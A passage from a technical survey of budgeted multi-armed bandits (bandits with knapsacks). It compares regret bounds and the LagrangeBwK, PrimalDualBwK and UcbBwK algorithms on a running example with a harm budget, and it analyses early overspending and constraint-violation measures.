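where C grows with the logarithm of T. Dividing by $c$ gives the relative error, and the result depends only on $cn$, the number of harms the arm has caused. So what limits the learner's knowledge of an arm's cost is how many harms it has seen from that arm, however many rounds it took to see them. The budget allows about B harms in all. Spread evenly over K arms, that is B/K each, for a relative error of about $\sqrt{K/B}$. A learner that misjudges costs by 5% can waste about 5% of its budget, and with it about 5% of OPT.

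No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. In the lower-bound example, every arm earns 1 in every round, and one arm's harm rate is lower than the others' by a fraction $\tfrac{1}{16}\sqrt{K/B}$. The budget runs out before the learner has seen enough harms to identify that arm reliably. Versions of the example differ in which arm has the lower harm rate, and for any algorithm there is a version in which it plays that arm at most $\tfrac34$ OPT times on average.

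In the running example, with K = 3, the two terms come to about 122 and 274, or 8% of the 5,000 together. These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, and the constants are a real gap in the theory. Those in the lower-bound proof (for a version with no time limit) guarantee a loss of only about 4 at this size. On the other side, Agrawal and Devanur reach the same rate with a simple algorithm that solves the linear program afresh in each round, using optimistic estimates and a slightly reduced budget. Sankararaman and Slivkins (2020), in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis*, give the reduction as a fraction

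$$3\left(\sqrt{\frac{K\log(KdT)}{B}} + \frac{K\log^2(KdT)}{B}\right)$$

of the budget, where d counts the limited resources including time. For the running example this is 1.63, which is more than the whole budget. At the same budget rate it drops below one half only when the run has nearly 60,000 rounds. Anyone running the algorithm on 10,000 rounds has to pick a smaller reduction by hand, and the proof as written then no longer covers the run.

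The rate is more useful for comparing designs. If the operator makes both the run and the budget four times as large, regret doubles while the reward quadruples. The guarantee is much weaker when the budget is small. At the budget of 25 from the earlier example of permanent harms, the benchmark falls to 200 and the two terms are 24 and 69, which add up to nearly half the benchmark before constants. When B is no larger than K, the second term is at least OPT, so the bound no longer guarantees any reward. The lower bound shows that this limit comes from the problem rather than the algorithm, because the learner runs out of budget before it has tried the arms often enough to compare them.

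A regret bound expressed only in terms of T can look small even when it is close to the best possible reward. For a budget of 25 over 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 173, which is small compared with the number of rounds, but the best possible reward is only 200.

### Balanced exploration

Badanidiyuru and colleagues give two algorithms that reach the worst-case rate. One penalizes the learner for each unit of cost, and the next section covers it. The other, balanced exploration, runs in phases of K rounds, one for each arm. At the start of a phase, it computes confidence intervals for every arm's reward and cost and discards every mix that is not optimal for any values in those intervals. In each arm's round, it draws from a surviving mix in which that arm's probability is at least half its maximum across the surviving mixes.

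Early in the running example, the learner can't rule out that the bold arm is harmless, so a mix that always plays it survives. Once the data show that the arm's harm rate is at least 0.20, every surviving mix plays it in at most half of the rounds. Exploration narrows automatically, and the learner keeps testing every arm that might still belong in the best mix.

The drawback is that the paper defines the search over surviving mixes mathematically but gives no procedure for computing it. The regret bound is also worse by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which hardly matters when there is one budget and a time limit.

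### When regret grows only logarithmically

In an ordinary bandit problem with a clear gap $\Delta$ between the best arm and the next, regret can be as low as order $K\log T/\Delta$, which is far below $\sqrt{T}$ for large $T$. Three groups have looked for similar results under a total budget, using quite different assumptions.

*Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (Flajolet and Jaillet, 2015) came first. Both later groups object that its algorithm needs advance knowledge of some features of the problem that a learner would not normally know. According to Li and colleagues, the bound for the general case grows like $2^{K+d}\log T$. Sankararaman and Slivkins add that the bound assumes a single best arm and scales with $c_{\min}^{-4}$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest mean cost of any arm. If $c_{\min}$ is the cautious arm's 0.05, that factor is 160,000.

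Sankararaman and Slivkins need no advance knowledge, but they require that only one resource besides time is limited and that the best mix consists of one arm, perhaps diluted with the null arm. The best mix must also be unique and give its arm a non-negligible share. The running example fails the single-arm requirement at a budget of 1,000, where the best mix needs both cautious and bold, but meets it at 400, where the best mix is cautious and null. When the requirements hold, their regret bound is of order $K\log T$ divided by the gap, or by the gap's square if the best arm's average budget use per round is very close to B/T. The gap compares what an arm earns with the value of the budget it uses. At a budget of 400, a harm is worth 8, so a bold round uses budget worth 2.0 to earn 0.8, and the gap is 1.2. Sankararaman and Slivkins measure regret against the best fixed mix, which is a slightly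 easier target than the linear program's value.

They also show that if either of the two main requirements fails, there is a wide range of problems on which every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

Li and colleagues allow any number of budgets and arms in the best mix. They assume that the budget grows in proportion to T, and that the linear program has a unique solution that uses exactly as many arms as there are binding limits. Their algorithm has two phases. It first samples all arms until it has established which of them belong in the best mix and which limits bind. It then plays only those arms and solves the program again in every round with whatever budget remains, a refined version of the steering rule above. Ye (2021), in *Bandits with Knapsacks via Online Linear Programming*, a set of slides on the joint work, states the resulting regret as

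$$O\left(\frac{d^4}{\sigma^2} + \frac{K\log T}{\sigma^2\delta^2}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest loss per round from dropping an arm that belongs in the mix or from being forced to use up a limit that does not bind. The other parameter, $\sigma$, is small when the arms in the mix use the binding resources in nearly the same proportions. Ye notes that without constant re-solving, the leftover budget alone makes regret grow like $\sqrt{T}$, as in the loss of 60 from the fixed three-to-one mix.

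A logarithmic upper bound for mixes of several arms is compatible with a $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound for the same kind of problem, because the two results hold different things fixed. In a logarithmic bound, the rewards and costs stay fixed as T grows, and the constant depends on how hard that particular problem is. In a square-root lower bound, T is fixed first, and the problem is then chosen to be hard for that T. In the example by Badanidiyuru and colleagues, the difference between the arms shrinks as the budget grows. If $\delta$ is as small as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the second term of the upper bound is of order $T\log T$, which is more than any learner could collect, so the bound holds trivially and doesn't conflict with the lower bound. Sankararaman and Slivkins similarly note that wherever their own lower bounds apply, the parameters in the bound from Li and colleagues make it at least $\sqrt{T}$.

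For a run of realistic length, the constants determine which result is relevant. In the running example, dropping the bold arm reduces reward by 0.1 per round and dropping the cautious arm reduces it by 0.18, so $\delta = 0.1$, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.005. The second term is then over 550,000, while the run can earn at most 10,000. Leaving aside hidden constants, the term falls below the worst-case rate only after roughly 150 billion rounds. The algorithm may well do far better than its bound, which is only a guarantee, but logarithmic regret is not a good reason for an operator with 10,000 rounds to choose an algorithm.

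### Reward that stays above a threshold

All of these results concern total reward, and a learner can have low regret while its reward swings widely from round to round. Sankararaman and Slivkins show that, for the algorithm they analyse, the number of rounds in which its mix falls short of the benchmark by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most of order $K/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For a shortfall of 0.1 in the running example, this bound is 300 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

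Feng and colleagues set a different goal. The operator names a satisfactory reward per round, $S$, and the learner tries to stay above it. Satisficing regret adds up the shortfalls,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{S - \mu(\pi_t),\,0\}\right],$$

where $\mu(\pi_t)$ is the mean reward of the round's mix. A good round does not make up for a bad one. The alternating learner described earlier, with zero ordinary regret, has satisficing regret of T/8 when $S$ is a quarter, because it falls short by a quarter in half of its rounds.

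The method wraps around an existing budgeted learner. It reserves part of the budget in case of bad luck and runs the learner for a short stretch. Then it averages the mixes the learner used, adds a little of the null arm, and plays the resulting mix for as long as the data are consistent with a mean reward above $S$ and a mean cost within the reduced budget rate. When they no longer are, it returns to the learner for a longer stretch. If $S$ is below the linear program's value $V$ and the budget grows in proportion to $T$, satisficing regret stays below a constant, however long the run. With balanced exploration as the underlying learner, the constant is roughly proportional to the number of arms divided by $V - S$. In the running example, $S = 0.4$ leaves a gap of 0.1, and raising $S$ to 0.49 would make the constant about ten times as large. If $S$ is out of reach, ordinary regret still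 grows no faster than that of the underlying learner, up to logarithmic factors.

In simulations of a shop with limited stock and ten possible prices, satisficing regret levelled off at runs of 500 to 1,000 customers, while the underlying learner's kept growing. The target was easy, at 1 in revenue per customer when 2.4 or 2.5 was possible. The theory also requires a large reserve. In the running example, the printed formula gives a reserve of about 4,400 harms, when the whole budget is only 1,000. For the shortest simulated runs, the formula's reserve exceeds the entire stock, so the simulations presumably used a smaller reserve.

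Although this method is designed for a total budget, it very probably also meets the policy-level per-round limit while it plays the mix it settles on, because that mix has passed a test that its expected cost is below the budget rate. There is no such assurance during the learning stretches, because the underlying learner only has to keep within its share of the total.

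## Running a learner against a total budget by pricing cost

A learner can approach the best mix of arms without solving the linear program. It sets a price per harm, subtracts the price of each arm's harms from that arm's reward, and favours the arm with the most reward left. It raises or lowers the price depending on how fast it is using the budget. In the running example, the right price is 2, which is the exchange rate between reward and harms found by the linear program.

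### From a limit to a price

The linear program maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below B/T per round. Its Lagrange function replaces the limit with a charge. With a price of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the value of a mixed policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_a \pi(a)\mu(a) + \lambda\left(\frac{B}{T} - \sum_a \pi(a)c(a)\right).$$

The price lowers a policy's value if its cost is above the budget rate and raises it if its cost is below. Suppose an opponent chooses the price to make this value as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above the budget rate, the opponent can push the value below any number by raising the price. Otherwise, the opponent does best with a price of zero, which leaves the policy's expected reward. The policy with the highest guaranteed value is therefore the solution of the linear program, and its value is V, or 0.5 in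 the running example.

A standard result on linear programs says that the order of moves doesn't matter. If the opponent sets the price first, the best reply is the arm with the highest score $\mu(a) - \lambda c(a)$:

| Price per harm | Null | Cautious | Bold | Value under the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
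| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 | 0.80 |

The right price is 2, where the value is lowest and the cautious and bold arms both score 0.3. They have to tie there, because if one arm in the best mix scored higher than the other, moving probability to it would improve the mix.

But at a price of exactly 2, the learner is indifferent between the two arms, so it has no reason to choose the three-to-one mix over any other. Playing the bold arm in every round is also a best reply, and over 10,000 rounds it would cause 2,500 harms. A fixed price of 1.9 makes the learner play only the bold arm, and a fixed price of 2.1 makes it play only the cautious arm, which causes 500 harms. An operator who estimates the price from an earlier study and keeps it fixed will probably get one of these two outcomes. The price has to change during the run for the total to land near 1,000 harms.

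### A game between arms and resources

Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, make the opponent a second learning procedure. The result is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The arm player picks an arm, and the resource player picks which limited resource to charge for. The running example has two resources, harm and time. Every arm, including the null arm, uses B/T = 0.1 units of time per round, so both resources have a budget of 1,000. When the players pick arm $a$ and resource $i$, the arm player receives

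$$\mathcal{L}(a,i) = \mu(a) + 1 - \frac{T}{B}\,c_i(a)$$

and the resource player loses the same amount. For time, the last two terms cancel and only the reward remains. For harm, T/B is 10, so an arm gains 1 and pays 10 times its harm probability:

| Arm | Charge for time | Charge for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Bold | 0.8 | −0.7 |

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the resource player charges for harm with probability $q$, the payoff is $0.4 + 0.5q$ for the cautious arm and $0.8 - 1.5q$ for the bold arm. Both equal 0.5 at $q = 0.2$. If the arm player plays bold with probability $x$ and cautious otherwise, the payoff is $0.4 + 0.4x$ under the time charge and $0.9 - 1.6x$ under the harm charge. These are equal at $x = 0.25$. So the arm player's equilibrium strategy is the best mix from the linear program, and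 the value of the game is V. The price is $q$ times T/B, which is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$.

Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, the price cannot exceed T/B. This cap does no harm because the equilibrium $q$ is at most 1 anyway. The null arm's payoff at equilibrium is $q$, no arm can earn more than V there, and V is at most 1. The cap is also the reciprocal of the null arm's slack, which is B/T. For constraints more general than a budget, *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) describes an adaptation of the same framework that works when the operator knows the slack in advance.

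### LagrangeBwK, round by round

Immorlica and colleagues call their algorithm LagrangeBwK. It needs T, B and two learning procedures with guarantees for payoffs that change over time in any way at all. For the arm player they use EXP3.P, a bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for each arm and draws arms at random according to the weights. For the resource player they use Hedge, which also keeps weights but needs to know what every option would have earned. Each round has four steps:

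1. EXP3.P draws an arm and Hedge draws a resource, without either seeing the other's choice.
2. The learner plays the arm and observes its reward and its use of every resource.
3. EXP3.P receives one number, the payoff for the arm and resource drawn, with the observed reward and cost in place of the means.
4. Hedge receives the payoff for each resource, including the ones it did not draw. The learner can compute all of them because it has seen how much of each resource the arm used.

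The run stops when total use of some resource exceeds its budget, or after round T.

Suppose the learner plays the bold arm, earns 1 and causes a harm. If Hedge drew harm, the payoff is $1 + 1 - 10 = -8$. If it drew time, the payoff is 1. Each harm lowers the arm player's payoff by $10q$ on average over Hedge's draw, so $10q$ is the current price.

The price depends on a single running total. Hedge multiplies a resource's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{payoff}}$ after each round, where $\eta$ is a step size. In the running example, with $N_t$ harms after $t$ rounds, the updates combine into

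$$\text{price} = \frac{10}{1 + e^{-10\eta\,(N_t - 0.1t)}}.$$

The term $N_t - 0.1t$ is the number of harms above or below a steady pace of one every ten rounds. The standard step size for 10,000 rounds and payoffs between −9 and 2 is about 0.0021. The price is then 5 when the learner is exactly on pace, and 2 when it is about 65 harms below pace. If the run ends with those 65 harms unused, they cost about 130 in reward. (The price begins at 5 here because Hedge gives both resources equal weight at first. Many related methods begin at zero, which matters for early overspending, the subject of the next section.)

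### How a moving price produces the mix

A learner that already knows the arms' scores plays the bold arm when the price is a little below 2. That arm causes 0.15 more harms per round than the steady pace, so the price rises. Above 2, the learner plays the cautious arm, which causes 0.05 fewer harms per round than the steady pace, so the price falls. Near 2, each harm raises the price by about 0.03 and each harmless round lowers it by about 0.003. Because the bold arm's excess is three times the cautious arm's shortfall, the price stays near 2 only if the learner plays three cautious rounds for every bold one. The learner therefore plays the bold arm in 25% of rounds without ever computing that share.

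A learner that has to estimate the scores reacts more slowly. The two arms' scores differ by 0.2 times the price's distance from 2. The difference is 0.2 at a price of 3 but only 0.02 at 2.1, which is hard to detect among payoffs that jump by 10 whenever a charged harm occurs. The price may therefore drift some way from 2 before the arm player changes its behaviour, and the bold arm's share drifts with it. When the price is near 2, one wrong choice loses little in the game, but a long run of the same wrong choice uses the budget much too fast or too slowly.

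### The regret proof and the factor T/B

The proof adds up each player's payoffs through round $\tau$, when the run stops. Let $R_1$ be the arm player's regret in the game and $R_2$ the resource player's.

Whatever mixture of charges the resource player has used so far, some arm earns at least V per round against it on average. The arm player earns almost as much as the best single arm, so its total payoff is at least $\tau V - R_1$, up to random noise. The resource player, in turn, has lost at most $R_2$ more than it would have lost by charging for one resource throughout. For every resource $i$, therefore,

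$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathcal{L}_t(a_t,i) \ge \tau V - R_1 - R_2 - \text{noise},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the payoff with the observed reward and cost. This is the sense in which average play is close to an equilibrium. The arm player's average mix does nearly as well as the best mix against a charge on any resource.

Now suppose harm is the resource that ran out. The learner has used more than B of it, so

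$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathcal{L}_t(a_t,\text{harm}) = \text{reward} + \tau - \frac{T}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}c_t < \text{reward} + \tau - T.$$

Combining the two inequalities gives a reward of at least $\tau V + (T - \tau)$ minus the error terms. Each round lost to an early stop would have been worth $V$, which is at most 1, so the extra $T - \tau$ covers the loss, and the total reward is at least $TV$ minus the errors. The game includes time as a resource so that the same argument works when the budget lasts until round $T$ and time runs out instead.

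For example, a learner that plays bold until the budget runs out stops around round 4,000 with a reward of 3,200. Its total payoff under a constant charge for harm is $3{,}200 + 4{,}000 - 10{,}000 = -2{,}800$. The first inequality requires this payoff to be at least 2,000 minus the errors, so the errors must add up to at least 4,800, which is impossible if both procedures have small regret.

The factor T/B comes from the size of the errors. A payoff can be as low as $1 - T/B$ and as high as 2, and regret bounds for EXP3.P and Hedge grow in proportion to this range. With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret against the best adaptive policy is at most of order

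$$\frac{T}{B}\sqrt{TK\log\frac{dT}{\delta}},$$

where d is the number of resources including time. If the budget is a fixed fraction of T, this is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. If B is of order $\sqrt{T}$ or smaller, the bound no longer guarantees any reward.

In the running example, $(T/B)\sqrt{TK}$ is about 1,730, compared with about 400 for the two terms of the optimal rate in the previous section. Including the logarithm for $\delta = 0.05$ raises it to 6,200, which exceeds the benchmark of 5,000. Even if the hidden constant is 1, the bound falls below the benchmark only at about 16,000 rounds. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the bound gives no useful guarantee to an operator with 10,000 rounds.

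### Letting any bandit algorithm pick the arms

Immorlica and colleagues describe LagrangeBwK as the first black-box reduction from bandits to bandits with knapsacks. A black-box reduction uses an existing algorithm without changing its internals. The proof above uses only the arm player's regret, $R_1$, so another algorithm with a suitable regret bound can replace EXP3.P without changing the rest of the argument.

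This saves a great deal of work when the choice in each round is more complicated than picking one of $K$ arms. An operator with information about each patient can plug in a contextual bandit algorithm, which chooses among rules that map patients to arms. With $|\Pi|$ such rules, regret is of order $(T/B)\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$, up to logarithmic factors. The operator can also plug in a learner that chooses a set of items in each round, or one that chooses a point from a continuous range, such as a dose. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025) still uses this template. Its method accepts any suitable pair of procedures, one for choosing arms and one for setting prices, and its regret bound also grows with the reciprocal of the budget rate.

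Slivkins gives three caveats. The first is that the arm-picking algorithm needs a high-probability regret bound against payoffs that depend on its own past choices, even if the operator only cares about expected reward. This rules out the most familiar bandit algorithms, which average an arm's past payoffs and assume that the average stays the same. The bold arm scores −0.45 at a price of 5 and 0.55 at a price of 1, so an average over both periods is a poor estimate of its current score.

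The bound must also hold for the game's payoffs, which may lack helpful structure that the rewards have. For instance, reward may rise smoothly with dose to a single peak while harm jumps at certain doses. Reward minus priced harm can then have several peaks, and an algorithm built for one peak may settle on the wrong one. Slivkins's last caveat is that the factor T/B makes the bounds weak when the budget or the best reward is much smaller than T.

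### PrimalDualBwK and the best ratio

Badanidiyuru and colleagues had already used moving prices in PrimalDualBwK, their alternative to balanced exploration. It picks the arm with the highest ratio of reward to priced resource use, or "bang per buck". At the optimal prices from the previous section, 2 per harm and 0.3 per round, the cautious and bold arms each have a reward equal to their priced resource use, so both ratios are 1. The null arm's ratio is 0.

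The algorithm plays each arm once and sets the price of every resource to 1. After that, each round has three steps:

1. For each arm, compute an upper confidence bound on its mean reward and a lower confidence bound on its mean use of each resource.
2. Play the arm with the highest ratio of optimistic reward to optimistic priced cost.
3. Multiply the price of each resource by $(1+\varepsilon)^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the lower confidence bound on the chosen arm's use of it and $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln d/B}$.

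In the running example $\varepsilon$ is about 0.026. Prices only rise, but the ratio rule depends on their relative size. Once the estimates are accurate, a bold round raises the price of harm faster than the price of time, because it uses 0.25 units of harm and 0.1 of time. A cautious round uses 0.05 and 0.1, so the price of harm falls relative to the price of time. The difference between harm and time used is again 0.15 for a bold round and 0.05 for a cautious one, so three cautious rounds balance one bold round, as before.

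The price update uses the estimated cost of the chosen arm rather than the harm that occurred. A run of bad luck therefore affects the price only through the estimates. An arm whose lower bound is still 0 adds nothing to the price, no matter how many harms it has just caused.

PrimalDualBwK avoids the factor T/B, and the proof for fixed, non-random rewards and costs shows why. The best mix earns OPT from resources worth at most B at prices that add up to 1. The chosen arm has the best ratio in every round, so each unit of priced resource use earns at least OPT/B. The price update ensures that the total priced use is close to the use of whichever resource runs out, which is about B. The shortfall is about $2\sqrt{B\ln d}$, a quantity that depends on the budget rather than on T. Together these steps give

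$$\text{reward} \ge \mathrm{OPT}\left(1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{B}} - \frac{K+1}{B}\right).$$

If every cost and reward in the running example exactly equaled its mean, the learner would lose at most about 283 out of 5,000, a bound with explicit constants. With random outcomes, the learner also loses reward through estimation errors, and the total loss matches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors.

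This better rate comes with less flexibility. As Immorlica and colleagues point out, the arm-picking rule in PrimalDualBwK uses the current prices and the full record of resource use, and the algorithm's two parts do not play a zero-sum game. With random outcomes, an operator cannot simply replace the ratio rule with another bandit algorithm, because the proof relies on that rule to keep estimation errors small.

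The ratio rule also never plays the null arm while another arm might earn a reward. With a budget of 400 harms, the best mix plays the cautious arm in 80% of rounds and the null arm in the rest. PrimalDualBwK would eventually favour the cautious arm in every round and use up the budget near round 8,000, about 2,000 rounds before the end. Both have an expected reward of about 3,200, but PrimalDualBwK would not suit an operator who wanted the service to last until the end.

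### UcbBwK, which solves for the mix directly

Sankararaman and Slivkins use the name UcbBwK for the optimistic algorithm of Agrawal and Devanur from the previous section. Each round, it solves the linear program with a slightly reduced budget and draws an arm from the resulting mix. It doesn't adjust a price, although solving the program also yields one.

Suppose that partway through the running example the confidence bounds allow a reward of 0.5 and a harm rate of 0.02 for the cautious arm, and 0.9 and 0.15 for the bold arm. If we leave out the budget reduction, the optimistic program plays the bold arm with probability 0.62. The true harm rate of that mix is 0.173, well above 0.10. As the learner collects data, the bounds close in on the true values and the probability of playing the bold arm falls towards 0.25.

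The learner can compute a bound on the excess. If the confidence bounds hold, the true expected cost of a round's mix is at most the reduced budget rate plus the average confidence radius of the arms, weighted by their probabilities in the mix. An operator can therefore log an upper bound on expected cost for every round. Late in a run, UcbBwK may come close to meeting the policy-level limit, though it wasn't designed to. PrimalDualBwK never comes close in this example while it is still alternating, because it plays one arm per round and each bold round has an expected cost of 0.25.

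UcbBwK runs in polynomial time, and with three arms the linear program takes almost no computation. With thousands of arms and a decision every few milliseconds, solving it each time may be too slow. Agrawal and Devanur also give faster variants that replace the full optimisation with simpler update steps.

### Choosing among the three

| | LagrangeBwK | PrimalDualBwK | UcbBwK |
|---|---|---|---|
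| How it picks an arm | Any suitable bandit algorithm, paid reward minus priced cost | Best optimistic ratio of reward to priced cost | Draw from the optimistic linear program's mix |
| Work per round | That of the plugged-in algorithm, plus one update per resource | About K × d steps | One linear program |
| Main terms of the regret bound in the running example, without constants and logarithms | 1,730 | 400 | 400 |
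| Main weakness | Weak guarantee when B is much smaller than T | Hard to adapt to other settings | Needs a budget reduction that is too large in theory for short runs |

UcbBwK is the best starting point for a small set of arms with stable rewards and costs, because the operator can see the mix of arms before the learner draws from it.

PrimalDualBwK makes sense when speed matters or there are many separate budgets. Its regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of d, and if each arm uses a few known resources, the work per round falls well below K × d. A platform with a separate budget for each of several thousand advertisers fits this description.

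LagrangeBwK is the one to use when a good bandit algorithm already exists for the operator's setting but no budgeted version does. It is the only one of the three whose parts do not assume fixed reward and cost distributions. The guarantee above does assume them, and a later section covers what guarantee remains without that assumption.

### What a price leaves open

The hard stop keeps all three methods within the total budget. The price, or the mix, only determines how much reward the learner collects before the stop. With a large enough budget and a long enough run, that reward is close to the benchmark.

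None of this limits the cost of a given round. The guarantee for LagrangeBwK concerns average play, and playing the bold arm for 2,500 rounds and then the cautious arm for 7,500 gives the same average as playing the bold arm with 25% probability in every round. An operator who wants a steady mix could play the average of the distributions the learner has used, as Feng and colleagues do in the method described earlier. After averaging over $t$ rounds, their bound on the expected shortfall in a single round includes a term of at least $(T/B)/\sqrt{t}$. In the running example, this term is still at least 0.1 after 10,000 rounds, as large as the best mix's entire advantage over the cautious arm.

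The price can also encourage long runs of costly rounds. Suppose an outage forces the learner to play the null arm for the first 2,000 rounds. It is then 200 harms below pace, and the LagrangeBwK formula gives a price of about 0.14. A learner that knows the arms' scores would then play the bold arm for about 900 rounds in a row, until the price is back at 2. People who arrive during those rounds face five times the risk they would under the cautious arm.

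## Why budgeted learners overspend early, and how to see it

A learner can stay within a total budget and still do most of its harm near the start of the run. This happens partly because a total budget doesn't restrict when the learner spends it, and partly because of how learners set prices and estimate costs. Overspending caused by those prices and estimates usually loses reward too, because the learner reaches the hard stop long before the end of the run. The most common measure of violation can miss both kinds of overspending entirely, since it lets later low-cost rounds cancel earlier high-cost ones.

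### The budget sets no timetable

In the running example, playing the bold arm for 2,500 rounds and then the cautious arm for 7,500 gives the same 5,000 in reward and the same 1,000 harms as the steady three-to-one mix. Neither the budget nor the regret distinguishes the two, but playing the bold arm first causes 625 harms in the first quarter of the run, compared with 250 for the steady mix.

Playing the arms in the opposite order would also give the same totals. In practice, learners tend to overspend early, because that is when they know least and have the most budget left. Liu and colleagues note that a learner with a total budget is almost as free in the early rounds as one with no limit. Recomputing the mix from the remaining budget corrects this only weakly at first. After 500 bold rounds, the learner is 75 harms over the steady pace, but the remaining budget per remaining round has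 dropped only from 0.100 to 0.092. The same excess at round 9,000 would cut it to 0.025. Elumar and colleagues point out that recomputing, moving prices and optimistic estimates do not keep cumulative cost under the allowed line at every round unless the designer adds a separate check.

### A price that starts at zero

Many learners start with a price of zero and change it by a fixed step size $\eta$ times the round's excess cost:

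$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\left(c_t - \frac{B}{T}\right)\right\}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, a learner that knows the arms' scores plays the bold arm until the penalty per harm reaches 2. Each of these rounds adds $0.01 \times 0.15 = 0.0015$ to the penalty on average, so this takes about 1,333 rounds. By then the learner has caused 333 harms, 200 more than the 133 allowed.

The figure of 200 does not depend on how costly the bold arm is. As long as the price stays above zero, adding up the updates gives

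$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} c_s - \frac{tB}{T} = \frac{\lambda_{t+1}}{\eta}.$$

The excess equals the price divided by the step size, here $2/0.01 = 200$. An arm with a higher cost would reach the same excess in fewer rounds. If the price has returned to zero, the formula gives the excess since it was last zero.

The Lagrange multiplier then hovers around 2 and the learner keeps to the allowed rate of 0.10, but it never makes up for the 200 excess harms. Its remaining budget of 667 harms lasts about 6,667 rounds, so the hard stop ends play near round 8,000. The reward is about 4,400, which is 600 below the benchmark.

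A learner that starts with a small positive Lagrange multiplier still overspends early if its updates are multiplicative. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) gives a general update that adds $\eta$ times the excess to a chosen function of the multiplier. If that function is the logarithm, raising the multiplier from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda$ takes an excess of $\ln(\lambda/\lambda_0)/\eta$. With a step size of 0.01, going from 0.1 to 2 takes about 300 excess harms.

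*Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020) and *The Best of Many Worlds* (2020) both use the same relation, which follows from the price update, to prove that play lasts nearly to the end. If the price never exceeds some cap, the excess is at most the cap divided by $\eta$, and the hard stop comes at most that excess divided by B/T rounds before the end.

The size of the excess therefore depends on the step size. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) studies constrained Markov decision processes, where each round is an episode of several steps and an action affects what the learner faces next. A bandit is the special case with one step and one state. For a bandit, the paper's step size is $\rho/\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the reward given up by some safe policy divided by that policy's slack. With the null arm as the safe policy,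 $\rho$ is $0.5/0.10 = 5$ and the step size is 0.05. At this step size, the start-up excess falls to 40 harms and the hard stop comes only about 400 rounds early. Making the run four times as long halves the step size and doubles the excess, so the excess grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the average excess per round shrinks.

A larger step size would shorten the start-up further. But each harm would move the price more, so an arm-picking procedure that has to learn the scores would have less time to measure them at any one price.

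### Costs that look lower than they are

The start-up calculation assumed that the learner knows how harmful the bold arm is. But a learner that uses optimistic estimates initially treats an untried arm as harmless. Designers accept this because, as Efroni and colleagues explain, underestimating harm ensures that the learner never wrongly rules out the best policy.

Suppose the learner knows everything except the bold arm's harm rate, which it estimates by taking the observed rate and subtracting the confidence radius that Elumar and colleagues use, $\sqrt{3\log t/n}$ after $n$ plays. If it plays the bold arm in every round, its estimate stays at zero for about 270 rounds and below 0.10 for about 900. By then the arm has caused about 225 harms, about 135 more than allowed.

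The learner overspends more when the optimistic cost estimate also sets the price, as in the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues. With a step size of 0.01, the price stays at zero for those 900 rounds because the estimated cost is within the limit, and then rises too slowly. When the budget runs out near round 4,000, the price is only about 1.5 and the bold arm still looks best.

Updating the price from observed harms, as LagrangeBwK does, removes part of this error. The price then reaches 2 on schedule at round 1,333. But if the learner still underestimates the bold arm's cost when it compares scores, it keeps playing bold until the price is about 3.8, around round 2,560. By then the excess is about 380 harms, nearly twice the 200 from the price start-up alone. Confidence intervals designed for rare events would reduce these numbers, but optimism would still raise them.

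### Net and positive-part violation

Net violation adds up each round's cost minus the allowed rate, so a cheap round offsets an expensive one. Positive-part violation counts only the excesses:

$$\text{net} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t - \frac{B}{T}\right), \qquad \text{positive part} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left\{0,\ x_t - \frac{B}{T}\right\}.$$

Here $x_t$ can be the policy's expected cost, the chosen arm's expected cost, or the cost that occurs. The choice matters a great deal for the positive part:

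| Schedule | Average net violation | Positive part by policy | Positive part by arm | Positive part by harms that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-to-one mix in every round | 0 | 0 | 375 | 900 |
| Bold for 2,500 rounds, then cautious | 0 | 375 | 375 | 900 |
| Cautious throughout | −500 | 0 | 0 | 450 |

The steady mix has no net violation, but its positive-part violation measured by arm is 375, because it plays the bold arm about 2,500 times and each play exceeds the limit by 0.15. Only the measure by policy distinguishes the steady mix from the front-loaded schedule. The last column doesn't help here because, when harms are all-or-nothing, it is 0.9 times the number of harms.

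A plus sign in a formula does not guarantee that a paper measures positive-part violation. Liu and colleagues, for example, apply it only after adding up the rounds. This stops different kinds of cost from cancelling each other, but rounds below the limit can still offset rounds above it.

The difference between positive-part and net violation is central to Efroni and colleagues' comparison of four algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program before each episode, and their positive-part violation by policy grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The other two adjust Lagrange multipliers. For these, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the net violation, which allows what they call "cancellation of errors". They believed this was a real property of multiplier methods rather than a gap in their proof, but left open whether any such method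 could do better. The question mattered in practice because multiplier methods need much less computation, and most safe reinforcement learning algorithms then in use were based on them.

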